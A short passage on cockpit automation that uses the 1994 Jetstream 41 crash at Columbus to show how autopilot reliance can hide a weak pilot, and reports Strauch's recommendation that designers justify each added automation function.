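Automation can also hide a weak pilot. In 1994 a Jetstream 41 turboprop crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, after its captain let it slow below its stall speed. The captain had failed two flight tests, one of them after flying an instrument approach poorly, but usually let the autopilot fly such approaches in service. The autopilot was also flying the approach that night and worked correctly, but it did not control the speed. Automating speed control might have saved the aircraft, but the airline would then have been even less likely to find out that the captain needed help.

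Strauch recommended that designers stop adding functions simply because the technology allows it. Pilots need enough functions to do the job, and designers should have to show that any others improve how pilots perform. By that test, a backup airspeed that keeps the autopilot working is easy to justify because it gives pilots less to do in an emergency, while an autothrottle with an exception that even instructors misunderstand is harder to justify.
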